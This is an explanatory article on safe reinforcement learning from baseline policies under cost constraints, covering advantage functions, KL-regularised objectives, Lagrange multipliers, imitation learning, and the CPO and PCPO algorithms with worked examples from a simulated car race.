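# Safe reinforcement learning from a baseline policy under constraints

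## What are the reward, the constraint and the baseline policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the constraint that some separately measured harm, such as collisions or excessive speed, must stay under a limit. Learning from scratch takes a lot of time and computing power, so engineers often give the agent an existing policy to draw on, called the baseline policy. For instance, it might imitate recordings of people doing the task. A baseline policy can speed up learning a good deal, but it can also be mediocre at the task or break the limit that the agent has to respect.

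*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) combines a reward, a constraint and a baseline policy in one problem and tests its solution on five simulated control tasks. In one of them, a car race, the agent drives round a track and earns reward for every tile it crosses. To keep the ride smooth, it may brake at most five times. The baseline policy comes from a human player's logged driving.

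### States, policies and the advantage function

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the car's position, speed and heading. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering, accelerating or braking. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when the car enters a bend at a certain speed, a policy might brake with probability 0.5 and coast with probability 0.5. Researchers call one run of the task an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it a trajectory. Because the policy's choices are random, and the effects of actions may be too, the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Most statements about a policy's quality or safety therefore refer to an average over trajectories, called the expected value and written E.

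The rewards along a trajectory are usually discounted before they are added up. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a tile that the car crosses a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a tile. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is intuitively better than cash later, and a sum over endless time may not be finite without it. Discounting is applied less strictly in practice. Yang and colleagues define their constraint with discounted costs but plot undiscounted costs against the limit, and a limit of "at most five brakings" refers to the actual number of brakings, with no discounting.

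The quantity that drives most of the algorithms in this field is the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. Suppose that from the entry of the bend the car collects, on average, another 40 units of discounted reward under its present policy. That is the value of the state, V. Suppose that braking now, and driving as usual afterwards, brings 43, while coasting brings 37. Those are the action values, Q. The advantage is the difference:

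A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So braking has an advantage of +3 and coasting has an advantage of −3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the advantage of a chess move as "how much that move gains over the player's habit".

Costs have an advantage function too. If the average number of future brakings is 3, but 3.4 if the car brakes now and 2.6 if it coasts, then braking has a cost advantage of 3.4 − 3 = +0.4. Braking instead of coasting adds only 0.8 to the expected total, not 1, because a car that coasts in too fast often has to brake later.

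Advantages matter because they link one policy to another. The difference in total reward between a new policy π′ and an old policy π obeys an exact identity:

J_R(π′) − J_R(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_R(s, a), measured against π, over the states and actions of π′

The average gives earlier states more weight, in line with the discounting. The same identity holds for cost. In principle, an agent can therefore predict the effect of changing its policy before doing so. But the average is over the states that the *new* policy reaches, and the agent only has data from the old one. Using the old policy's states instead introduces only a small error when the two policies are close, which is why so many algorithms change the policy in small steps.

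### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if tyre wear affects the car's grip, the state has to include tyre wear.

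A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. In the formulation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the feasible policies are those whose expected total cost stays within every limit, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. With a single cost, that means maximising

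J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ h_C.

In the car race, C is 1 at every step where the car brakes and 0 elsewhere, and the cost limit h_C is 5.

The designer could instead include the cost in the reward, for example by deducting two tiles for each braking. But then the designer has to guess how large the deduction should be, and the number of brakings depends on that guess. A constraint lets the designer set the limit on brakings directly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that keeping the cost separate from the reward stops an agent from exploiting the reward function through harmful behaviour. This is true only for harms that the cost function covers, so a car with a braking limit can still scrape along the barrier.

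Constraints can also force the optimal policy to randomise. Without them, a problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. The 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proved that, whenever any feasible policy exists, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a non-random one. For example, if a fast line round the track crosses 70 tiles with 8 brakings and a slow line crosses 50 with 4, only the slow line meets the limit of 5 on its own. Ignoring discounting, taking the fast line on a quarter of laps gives an average of exactly 5 brakings and 55 tiles, which beats always driving slowly. The constraint allows the laps with 8 brakings because it limits only the average.

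### The baseline and the distance from it

Yang and colleagues say a baseline can come from demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task. For the car race, they used a standard learning algorithm to train a neural network to imitate a human player from that player's data. For a traffic task, they used the policy from an earlier safe-learning run. Wendl and colleagues get their baseline from scarce recorded data or from a simulator that does not quite match reality. A hand-written controller could also serve as a baseline, but Yang and colleagues left rule-based baselines to future work.

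It would be simplest to copy the baseline into the agent and carry on training from there. Often that is impossible, because the engineers have no access to the baseline's parameters or want a network of a different design. What the agent can do is compare its own action probabilities with the baseline's, state by state. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π(s) ‖ π_B(s)) = Σ π(a|s) ln [ π(a|s) / π_B(a|s) ]

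where π_B is the baseline and the sum runs over the actions. It is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. If the baseline brakes at the bend with probability 0.5 and the agent with probability 0.1, the divergence is 0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.9 × ln 1.8, or about 0.37. Swap the roles and it comes to about 0.51, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order matters.

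The order matters in practice. In the form above, the divergence is infinite if the agent takes an action that the baseline never takes. If the baseline is a hand-written controller that always does the same thing in the same state, the agent therefore cannot depart from it unless someone adds a little randomness to the controller. For steering, which is continuous, Yang and colleagues use policies that draw each action from a normal distribution. For two such distributions with the same spread σ, the divergence in one dimension is the squared gap between their means, divided by 2σ². When σ is small, even a small correction produces a large divergence.

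Adding up the divergence along the agent's trajectories gives the third total:

J_D(π) = E[ Σ γ^t KL(π(s_t) ‖ π_B(s_t)) ] ≤ h_D.

The distance limit h_D is a setting of the algorithm, whereas the cost limit is part of the task and must not be relaxed to make learning easier. Yang and colleagues let h_D change during training because they do not assume that the baseline satisfies the cost constraint. J_D is computed over the states *the agent* visits. If the agent drives faster than the demonstrator ever did, it reaches situations that the recordings do not contain, and the baseline's probabilities there are a neural network's extrapolation.

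### Kinds of baseline

A baseline can be flawed in different ways, and Yang and colleagues built three kinds to test. Their low-cost baseline has an expected cost near zero and a poor reward. Their over-limit baseline has a higher reward than the low-cost one, but its expected cost is above the limit h_C. Their near-limit baseline has an expected cost close to h_C, but its reward may not be the best available at that cost. Real baselines may not fit these types neatly. In the car race, the baseline that imitates the human player earned a reward of only about 5 and did not solve the task. A baseline could also be both bad at the task and over the limit.

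These labels depend on both the baseline and the limit. A driver who brakes eight times a lap is within a limit of ten but over a limit of five. A policy that met the limit in an earlier task can therefore violate a stricter one when it is reused. This is the "constraint mismatch" in the 2021 title.

### What "safe" can mean

Papers in this field use the word "safe" for guarantees of very different strength.

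The weakest requirement is that the final policy satisfies the constraint, J_C(π_final) ≤ h_C. This is enough when all training takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many algorithms for CMDPs guarantee only this and may violate the constraint during learning.

A stronger requirement is that the constraint also hold during training, so that J_C(π_n) ≤ h_C for every policy π_n the agent runs. Achiam and colleagues motivate this with an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product and could injure people working nearby. Wendl and colleagues note that low reward during learning, by contrast, is tolerable.

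Neither demand says much about any single episode. For that one needs a condition such as

P( total cost of the episode > h_C ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small probability that the designer chooses. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that suits robots: the probability of staying inside a safe region for the whole episode must be at least 1 − δ. They stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected total cost. There are further variants. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations, some of which require the limit to hold with probability 1.

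*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a small example of the gap. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. A final policy with these costs is safe in the weakest sense but fails any episode-level requirement with δ below 10%.

The gap also appears in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, on a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost limit of 25. Over three training runs, the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The policies also performed poorly at the task, with an average return of 2.9. Three rival algorithms reached about 25, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, well over the limit. Three runs on one task are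 thin evidence about CPO in general, but they show that, outside textbook examples too, a policy can have an acceptable average cost and still do very badly in its worst episodes.

A very tight limit on expected cost does control single episodes. Suppose the cost is the number of time steps that the agent spends in an unsafe state. The probability of entering an unsafe state at all cannot exceed the expected number of such steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations. An expected number below 0.01 therefore guarantees a probability below 1%. But this limit is stricter than necessary. A robot that bumps into something in one episode out of 200, and then stays stuck against it for 50 steps, meets the 1% requirement with a probability of 0.5%, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.25, which is 25 times the limit.

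Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm is safe "with high probability", where the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. This means that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its *expected* cost under the limit. Individual episodes may still exceed it, as they acknowledge. Yang and colleagues write of constraint satisfaction "on every learning episode", but their formal constraint, J_C ≤ h_C, limits an average, so their claim is best read as one about each policy during training.

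### The problem as posed in 2021

Yang and colleagues compare their agent to a person driving an unfamiliar vehicle, who relies on existing driving skills but adapts them cautiously. The agent must find a policy with the highest reward J_R that keeps the cost J_C within the limit h_C, and it may use closeness to a baseline policy to help it search. The baseline is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. The agent also doesn't know beforehand how good the baseline is, so it has to stay close to it for a while to find out what reward and cost that brings. A baseline that exceeds the limit can still be useful because it may show the agent how to earn reward.

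Other researchers make stronger assumptions. Wendl and colleagues assume a baseline that satisfies the constraint under every model of the world consistent with what the agent knows at the start. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays under the limit by a fixed margin in all such models. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without prior knowledge no policy can be certified before the agent has tried it. If they are right, an agent in the 2021 problem, guided only by an unvetted baseline, cannot guarantee safety from its first episode, and an algorithm such as Yang and colleagues' SPACE can at most detect a violation and correct it quickly.

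## How do reward, closeness to the baseline and constraint violation trade off?

A problem with one state and two actions can show how reward, cost and distance from the baseline interact. Suppose a car chooses once per lap whether to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while driving slowly has a reward and cost of 0. If the car drives fast with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. With a limit of 0.3 on expected cost, the best allowed policy is p = 0.3.

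### An unsafe baseline and a cautious one

Now add a baseline that drives fast with probability p_B = 0.8. The divergence of the best allowed policy from this baseline is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

All the other allowed policies have a lower p and are further from the baseline. A distance limit h_D below 0.58 therefore leaves no allowed policy. If h_D is 0.1, for example, the most careful policy within that distance still drives fast on about 60% of laps, which is twice the cost limit.

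A cautious baseline with p_B = 0.05 already satisfies the cost limit, so at least one policy is allowed however small h_D is. But the best policy that meets the cost limit, p = 0.3, has a divergence of 0.32 from the baseline. With h_D at 0.1, the car can drive fast on at most 17% of laps and loses more than 40% of the reward it could safely have earned.

So the same tight limit on distance makes the car unsafe with one baseline and merely slow with the other. A limit of 0.6 would allow the best policy in both cases, but the designer can only calculate that number after solving the problem. With a very loose limit, the baseline gives the agent little guidance.

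### Replacing limits with prices

Instead of setting limits on cost and distance, the designer can charge for them. The agent then maximises

E[R] − λ E[C] − β KL(π ‖ π_B),

where λ is the charge per unit of cost and β is the charge per unit of divergence. This weighted problem has an exact solution:

π*(a) = π_B(a) exp[ (R(a) − λC(a)) / β ] / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the baseline's probabilities, multiplies up the actions whose reward exceeds their charge, and multiplies down the rest.

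The proof is short. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it for a general reward, which here is R − λC. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered it, largely independently.

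With two actions it is easiest to work with odds. Write logit p for ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds of driving fast. Then

logit p = logit p_B + (1 − λ)/β.

With the unsafe baseline and β = 1, an agent with no penalty on cost (λ = 0) drives fast with probability 0.92, so it is even less safe than the baseline. With a penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost, driving fast gives a net reward of −0.5 each time. The agent still drives fast on 71% of laps because moving away from the baseline is also penalized. Lowering p to 0.3 takes a λ of about 3.2.

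### What the price of safety measures

λ is what mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, and it can be read as a price in a precise sense. When λ is set so that the policy just meets the cost limit, it equals the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens. Suppose the limit in the example goes from 0.30 to 0.31. The objective improves by 0.032, as a price of 3.2 implies. But only 0.010 of that is extra reward. The other 0.022 comes from moving closer to the baseline. It would be a mistake, then, to read a high λ as a sign that safety is costing the agent a lot of reward. Here more than two thirds of the price comes from the designer's own decision to penalise distance from an unsafe baseline.

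The λ that holds p at 0.3 is

λ = 1 + β (logit p_B − logit 0.3).

The bracket is positive when the baseline drives fast more often than the limit allows, and negative when it does so less often. Raising β therefore increases the constraint's Lagrange multiplier with an unsafe baseline and decreases it with a cautious one. With the cautious baseline, the multiplier reaches zero at a β of about 0.48. Above that value, the distance penalty alone makes the agent drive fast less often than the limit allows.

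| Weight on distance, β | Price λ needed, unsafe baseline (0.8) | Price λ needed, cautious baseline (0.05) | Resulting p, cautious baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.08 |

β is a price as well. If the designer sets a distance limit instead of a penalty, β becomes the multiplier of that limit. With the cautious baseline and h_D = 0.1 it comes to about 0.7, so raising h_D by 0.01 gains about 0.007 of reward. With the unsafe baseline and the same h_D, no prices work, because no policy satisfies both limits. An algorithm that raises the price of whichever limit the agent is violating would then go on raising prices for ever.

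A distance penalty also makes λ easier to set. Without one, the car in the example always drives fast when λ is below 1 and never does when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every p is equally good, so no value of λ singles out p = 0.3. With the penalty at β = 1 and the unsafe baseline, raising λ from 3.2 to 3.3 only lowers p from 0.31 to 0.29. Algorithms usually find λ by adjusting it during training, so a small error in λ should not flip the policy from one extreme to the other.

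### From one decision to many

In a problem with a single state, as in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the exponent contains the immediate reward. When an action also affects later states, the exponent has to contain the action's long-run value, as *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. That value includes future penalties for distance from the baseline. Entering a bend fast may bring a high immediate reward but have a low long-run value if the agent must then depart from the baseline at every step to stay on the track.

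Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, derived the same kind of solution for an algorithm that learns under a cost constraint. In the notation used here, each update has the form

new policy ∝ current policy × exp[ (A_R − λA_C) / β ],

where A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. The reference here is the agent's own current policy, so β only controls how far one update goes. In the two-action example with λ = 0 and β = 1, successive updates from 0.8 would give 0.92, then 0.97, and eventually approach 1. A fixed baseline would keep the agent at 0.92 however long it trained. KL penalties of both kinds are common, sometimes in the same algorithm, and they do quite different jobs: one slows the learner down, and the other changes where it ends up.

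### Imitation

The oldest way to use a baseline is to copy it. In behaviour cloning, the learner trains on recorded data to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This requires no reward function and no trial and error. It may be enough if the demonstrator does the task well and stays within the constraint limit.

The classic objection to cloning an expert is that one error can take the clone into a state that no demonstration covers, where it errs again. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a clone that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If the cost per step is at most 1, the extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 out of a possible 100.

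Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The answers are added to the training data, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the gain over cloning is large. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. DAgger also requires an expert who can answer questions during training and a learner that is free to make mistakes while the answers are collected.

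More recent theory is more favourable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. It proves that if the expert never randomises and the learner uses the same network at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. It also proves that querying the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. The result assumes that the learner's network can represent the expert exactly. If the expert randomises, growth with the square of the length can still be unavoidable. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap in reward between the clone and the expert did not grow with the length of the task, as the theory predicts when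 total reward is kept on a fixed scale.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trained the learner to produce pairs that the classifier would misclassify as the expert's. Because the learner has to reproduce whole patterns of behaviour, the classifier can detect when it drifts away from the demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to produce the expert.

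None of this helps if the baseline breaks the limit. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, and both their guarantee and DAgger's compare the learner with the expert, however good or bad the expert is. A GAIL learner that exactly matches the expert's state-action pairs also has exactly the expert's expected cost, because expected reward and expected cost are both sums over the pairs that a policy visits. In the two-action example, perfect imitation gives p = 0.8 with the unsafe baseline and p = 0.05 with the cautious one.

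### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

An obvious improvement is to clone the baseline and then improve the clone by trial and error. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) did this with a simulated five-fingered robot hand that had to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. When the only reward was for finishing the task, a hand that started from random movements never succeeded on three of the four tasks, so it had nothing to learn from. A cloned policy usually failed too, but its attempts gave the learner a useful start. For example, the hand could often pick up the hammer, though it seldom swung it close to the nail.

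The learner does not keep the baseline itself. Once fine-tuning begins, the objective no longer includes the demonstrations. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that demonstrations of hitting the nail become useful only after the learner can hold the hammer properly, and that by then a learner that used them only at the start may have lost what they taught.

A learner that starts as a copy of the unsafe baseline drives fast on 80% of its first laps and keeps exceeding the limit until the constraint takes effect. These early violations may not matter in a simulator. Starting from the cautious baseline avoids them, but fine-tuning on reward alone then moves p towards 1, so the safe start doesn't prevent later violations.

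Yang and colleagues warn that a very confident baseline can also stop the learner from exploring. If the baseline drives fast on one lap in a thousand, the learner sees the result of driving fast only about once in a thousand laps. The learning signal is weak too. In the two-action example, the slope of the expected reward with respect to logit p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

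### A fixed penalty on distance

A constant β keeps the baseline in the objective throughout training. The learner can still improve on the baseline, but departing from it is worthwhile only when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) credit this approach with solving tasks that standard deep reinforcement learning had not, but also show how it can fail.

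Its built-in weakness is that the pull toward the baseline never ends. With the cautious baseline and β = 1, the agent settles at p = 0.13 although 0.3 is allowed, and more training does not change that. With the unsafe baseline, the penalty on cost must always counteract the pull. The weight β is also hard to choose, because a value small enough to let the agent leave a poor baseline may be too small to help it much at the start, when it needs help most.

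Rudner and colleagues found a less obvious fault in the usual baseline, a neural network that predicts the mean and spread of a normal distribution over actions in each state. For a robot hand opening a door, the predicted spread was small along the demonstrated paths and collapsed to nearly zero elsewhere, where it should be wide because the network has no demonstrations to go on. The penalty for departing from the baseline grows as the spread narrows, so a gap of 0.2 between the means adds 2 to the divergence when the spread is 0.1, and 200 when it is 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest where the baseline is least reliable, and the gradients can grow so large that training becomes unstable.

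Setting a minimum spread prevents the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards a poor guess. Rudner and colleagues instead built the baseline from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, and the learner did much better on their locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. The method corrects the baseline's confidence, but it doesn't help when a demonstrator drives too fast on familiar roads, because the model's confidence about what the demonstrator would do there is justified.

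### A penalty that fades

If the baseline is most useful early on, its weight can shrink as training proceeds. Rajeswaran and colleagues combined this with cloning in their algorithm, the demonstration augmented policy gradient. After cloning, the learner follows the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient plus an extra term that raises the probability of the demonstrated actions. At iteration k that term has a weight of

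0.1 × 0.95^k × the largest advantage in the current batch.

The rationale for shrinking the demonstration term over time is that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the learner's own at the start, but once the learner is about as good as the demonstrator, the term would only bias it. The hand needed 30 to 55 iterations to reach 90% success on the four tasks, by which time the factor 0.95^k had fallen from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.06. The method needed almost 30 times fewer samples than reinforcement learning from scratch on the pen-turning task and about 17 times fewer on the ball-moving task, even though learning from scratch used a carefully designed reward. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied the method to real robot hands.

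Unlike the KL penalty used so far, their extra term applies only in states that the demonstrator visited. It therefore never relies on a network's prediction of what the demonstrator would do elsewhere, but it also gives no guidance in those other states.

Fading the distance penalty causes trouble when there is also a cost limit. With the cautious baseline and no penalty on cost (λ = 0), p is 0.13 at β = 1. It rises to the ideal value of 0.3 at β = 0.48, but reaches 0.74 at β = 0.25, far over the limit. The distance penalty was keeping the agent safe, and the schedule removed it. With the unsafe baseline, λ = 3.2 is right at β = 1, but if λ stays there while β falls to 0.5, p drops to 0.04 and the agent gives up most of the reward it was allowed to earn. So as β falls, λ has to rise to keep p at 0.3 with the cautious baseline once p reaches that value, and fall with the unsafe one. A schedule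 based only on the iteration count can't determine which change is needed.

Yang and colleagues criticise fading penalties on similar grounds and compare their own method with two of them. But the fading rule they print raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 at each iteration, which moves any positive weight towards 1. They set the weight to 1, so under this rule it never changes. Unless their code did something else, the comparison provides little evidence about penalties that do fade.

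### Letting the learner decide when to stop

Later work has mostly tried to replace the schedule with a measurement. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attempts. One method imitates a demonstrated action only where the learner's own value estimates are higher for that action, and another sets the weight by comparing the guided learner with a second learner trained only on rewards. In the paper's own method, a random draw decides whether the expert or the learner acts for each block of 100 steps. The expert's share of the blocks rises when its blocks earn more reward than the learner's from similar states, and falls when they earn less.

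They had to add a penalty for using the expert here too. Once the learner equals the expert, the difference is zero and the expert's share stops changing, so the learner might never act alone. Without the penalty, the expert's share was still above zero at the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks. When the penalty was too high, the share fell to zero before the expert had helped much. They also tried schedules that reduced the share to zero over 1, 2.5 and 5 million steps, but no single schedule worked on all their tasks.

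This solves the timing problem for reward. But the objective has no cost term, so the method withdraws a cautious expert as soon as the learner earns more reward than the expert. In the two-action example, that happens when p rises above 0.05, and after that nothing stops the learner from driving fast on every lap.

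## How is a learner held to a constraint while it improves?

Even without a baseline policy, an algorithm that enforces a cost limit has to keep adjusting how strongly it discourages cost as the policy changes. It can raise or lower the penalty weight λ according to how far the current policy's cost is above or below the limit, or it can restrict each update to policies predicted to satisfy the limit.

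### Adjusting the price during training

The primal-dual method alternates between the policy and the price. With λ fixed, the learner improves its policy using the combined advantage A_R − λA_C. Then it updates λ:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α [ J_C(π) − h_C ])

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit, falls while the policy is under it, and never goes below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this turns standard algorithms into constrained ones with few code changes, but also that it can oscillate.

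The oscillation is easy to reproduce with the car that chooses once per lap whether to drive fast, under a limit of 0.3 on the probability p that it does. Suppose it starts at p = 0.05 with λ = 0, each policy update adds (1 − λ)/2 to logit p, and α is 0.5. The car first exceeds the limit at update 5, but the updates keep raising p until λ passes 1 at update 11, when p is 0.84. Because p is still over the limit, λ keeps rising and reaches 2.4 by the time p is back under 0.3 at update 18. λ is then far too high and takes another dozen updates to fall below 1. Meanwhile p drops to 0.002 and the car gets almost no reward. At update 44 p exceeds the limit again, and the oscillation continues indefinitely.

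Achiam and colleagues saw the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. Under primal-dual training, its cost stayed near the limit until it learned to run properly, at around iteration 350, and then rose sharply because λ was too low for the faster ant. Starting with a very high λ isn't a good fix. In simpler tasks with a point-shaped robot, an initial λ of 1,000 prevented violations but greatly reduced reward, and λ could still fall too far before the robot learned something new and dangerous. A fixed penalty did no better. With a penalty of 1 the ant ran up huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

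Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the standard rule makes λ a running sum of past violations, which engineers call an integral controller. Such a controller responds late and keeps acting after the violation has ended. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding a term proportional to the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, which gives the PID controller used in thermostats and cruise control. In the car example, adding only a proportional term of 2(p − 0.3) to the running sum lowers the peak in p from 0.84 to 0.62. After that, p dips only to 0.22 and settles at 0.3. But the car still spends the same 13 updates over the limit at the start.

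Zhang and colleagues go further by estimating how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ, so that the multiplier can cancel the drift. They tested three multiplier rules with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated racing-car task. The learner was over the limit for 81% of training with the standard rule, 72% with PID and 47% with their own. With another algorithm, TD3, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%, so the benefit depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Their rule also starts with a loosened limit and tightens it gradually to avoid sudden jumps in λ. This makes training smoother but deliberately allows violations early on.

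Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust the correction to how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. Where the cost is steep, a small step brings the policy back to the limit and a large one overshoots. Where it is flat, the policy has to move further. Their effective multiplier is

λ + α × (excess over the limit) / (squared slope of the cost).

The extra term is again proportional, but it switches off below the limit and its strength varies with the terrain. The paper proves that this term leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, and reports faster recovery from violations than with other primal-dual and penalty methods.

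The instability gets worse when a neural network has to predict a separate multiplier for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of this to the network generalising high multipliers from a hazard to the safe states around it. Its remedy, like the others, is a term that responds immediately to the current violation.

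These changes make violations during training smaller or shorter, but they don't rule them out, because the learner adjusts λ only after it has measured a cost.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the limit, so their algorithm, CPO, predicts the cost of an update before making it. It uses a linear approximation around the current policy. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters, g the gradient of the reward and a the gradient of the cost. Let b = J_C(π) − h_C be the current excess, which is negative for a policy under the limit. CPO then looks for the Δ that maximises

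gᵀΔ, subject to b + aᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The last condition is the trust region. The matrix H converts a change in parameters into an approximate KL divergence from the current policy, and δ is the largest divergence allowed. CPO recalculates the multiplier for the cost constraint at every update rather than carrying one over from an earlier policy. It then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

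Sometimes no step will do. The largest reduction in cost that the linear approximation allows within the trust region is

m = √(2δ aᵀH⁻¹a).

A policy that is over the limit by less than m can return in one update. If the excess is larger, CPO does not use the reward and takes the longest permitted step in the direction that lowers cost fastest. Recovery can then take many updates. With δ = 0.0001, the car that drives fast on 80% of laps can lower that share by only about 0.6 percentage points in its first update, and needs about 75 updates to get down to 30%.

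In the tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in two tasks with the point robot, and close to it with the ant and a simulated humanoid. In most of the tasks, they gave CPO a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. CPO slightly exceeded the limit without that margin.

### A reward step, then a projection

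The four researchers who posed the 2021 baseline problem had already published an alternative to CPO. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), or PCPO, the learner first takes the best trust-region step for reward and ignores the cost. It then replaces the result with the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. (The unrelated *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) uses the same abbreviation.) Both stages have exact solutions, which combine into one formula:

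θ_new = θ + s H⁻¹g − max(0, (s aᵀH⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a)) L⁻¹a, with s = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g).

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters. The reward step is s H⁻¹g, where s scales it to reach the edge of the trust region. In the fraction's numerator, s aᵀH⁻¹g is the cost that the reward step is predicted to add and b is the existing excess, so their sum is the predicted excess after the step. Dividing by aᵀL⁻¹a gives the length of the correction that removes this excess, and L⁻¹a is the correction's direction. If the predicted excess is negative, the max makes the correction zero.

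The matrix L defines what "nearest" means. Setting L = H measures distance by KL divergence, and setting L to the identity matrix uses ordinary distance between parameters. Yang and colleagues found that reward improved more steadily with KL divergence, while ordinary distance kept the cost lower but made the reward fluctuate in several tasks.

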